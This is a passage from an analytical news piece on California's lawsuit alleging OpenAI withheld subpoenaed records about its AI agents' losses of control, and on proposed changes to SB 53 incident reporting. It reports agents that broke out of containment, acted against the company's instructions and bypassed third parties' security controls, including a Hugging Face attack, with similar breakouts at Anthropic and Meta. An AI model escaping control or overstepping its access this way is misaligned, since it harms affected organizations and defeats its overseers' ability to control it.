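OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The state alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire.

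Even if this is true, it is different from lying. Readers can see that a redacted page is missing something, but they can't tell when a summary omits a bad result. A company may also have lawful grounds to withhold documents, such as legal privilege, or may object that a subpoena is too broad. A request for information on every known loss of control could require OpenAI to hand over details of security flaws that the affected organizations have not yet fixed. None of this would justify refusing to provide, in suitable confidence, a basic list of incidents with dates and the organizations affected.

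The attorney general would usually ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which would let the state get the documents without first proving that OpenAI deceived anyone. Federal officials have no such power under the voluntary framework of June 2026. Vinyas mentions the alleged stonewalling separately from the violations the state lists, which suggests that the allegation serves mainly to support the request for a court order. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did withhold the full list, it is hard to believe that the company made its public statements about transparency in good faith. The argument has some force, although a company can sincerely favor industry-wide reporting rules while its lawyers resist a particular subpoena.

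### OpenAI's reply, and the law it asked for

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. He cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to. The state says the opposite, and their correspondence should show which account is more accurate.

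Pusateri's point about other companies has some support. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. The similar breakouts might explain why OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but they would not excuse a false assurance that it had contained them. A better comparison would be with what the other companies had promised the public.

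In August, three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would close the gap that left the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules. OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing the change after opposing the original law.

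The definition is still too narrow to count every incident. An agent that took over OpenAI's own systems would not qualify, because it would not have bypassed a third party's controls. An agent that used another company's computers without touching confidential data might not qualify either. Under this definition, OpenAI could truthfully report a number well below 80. The legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to report every loss of control in a simple log and give details only of the serious ones.
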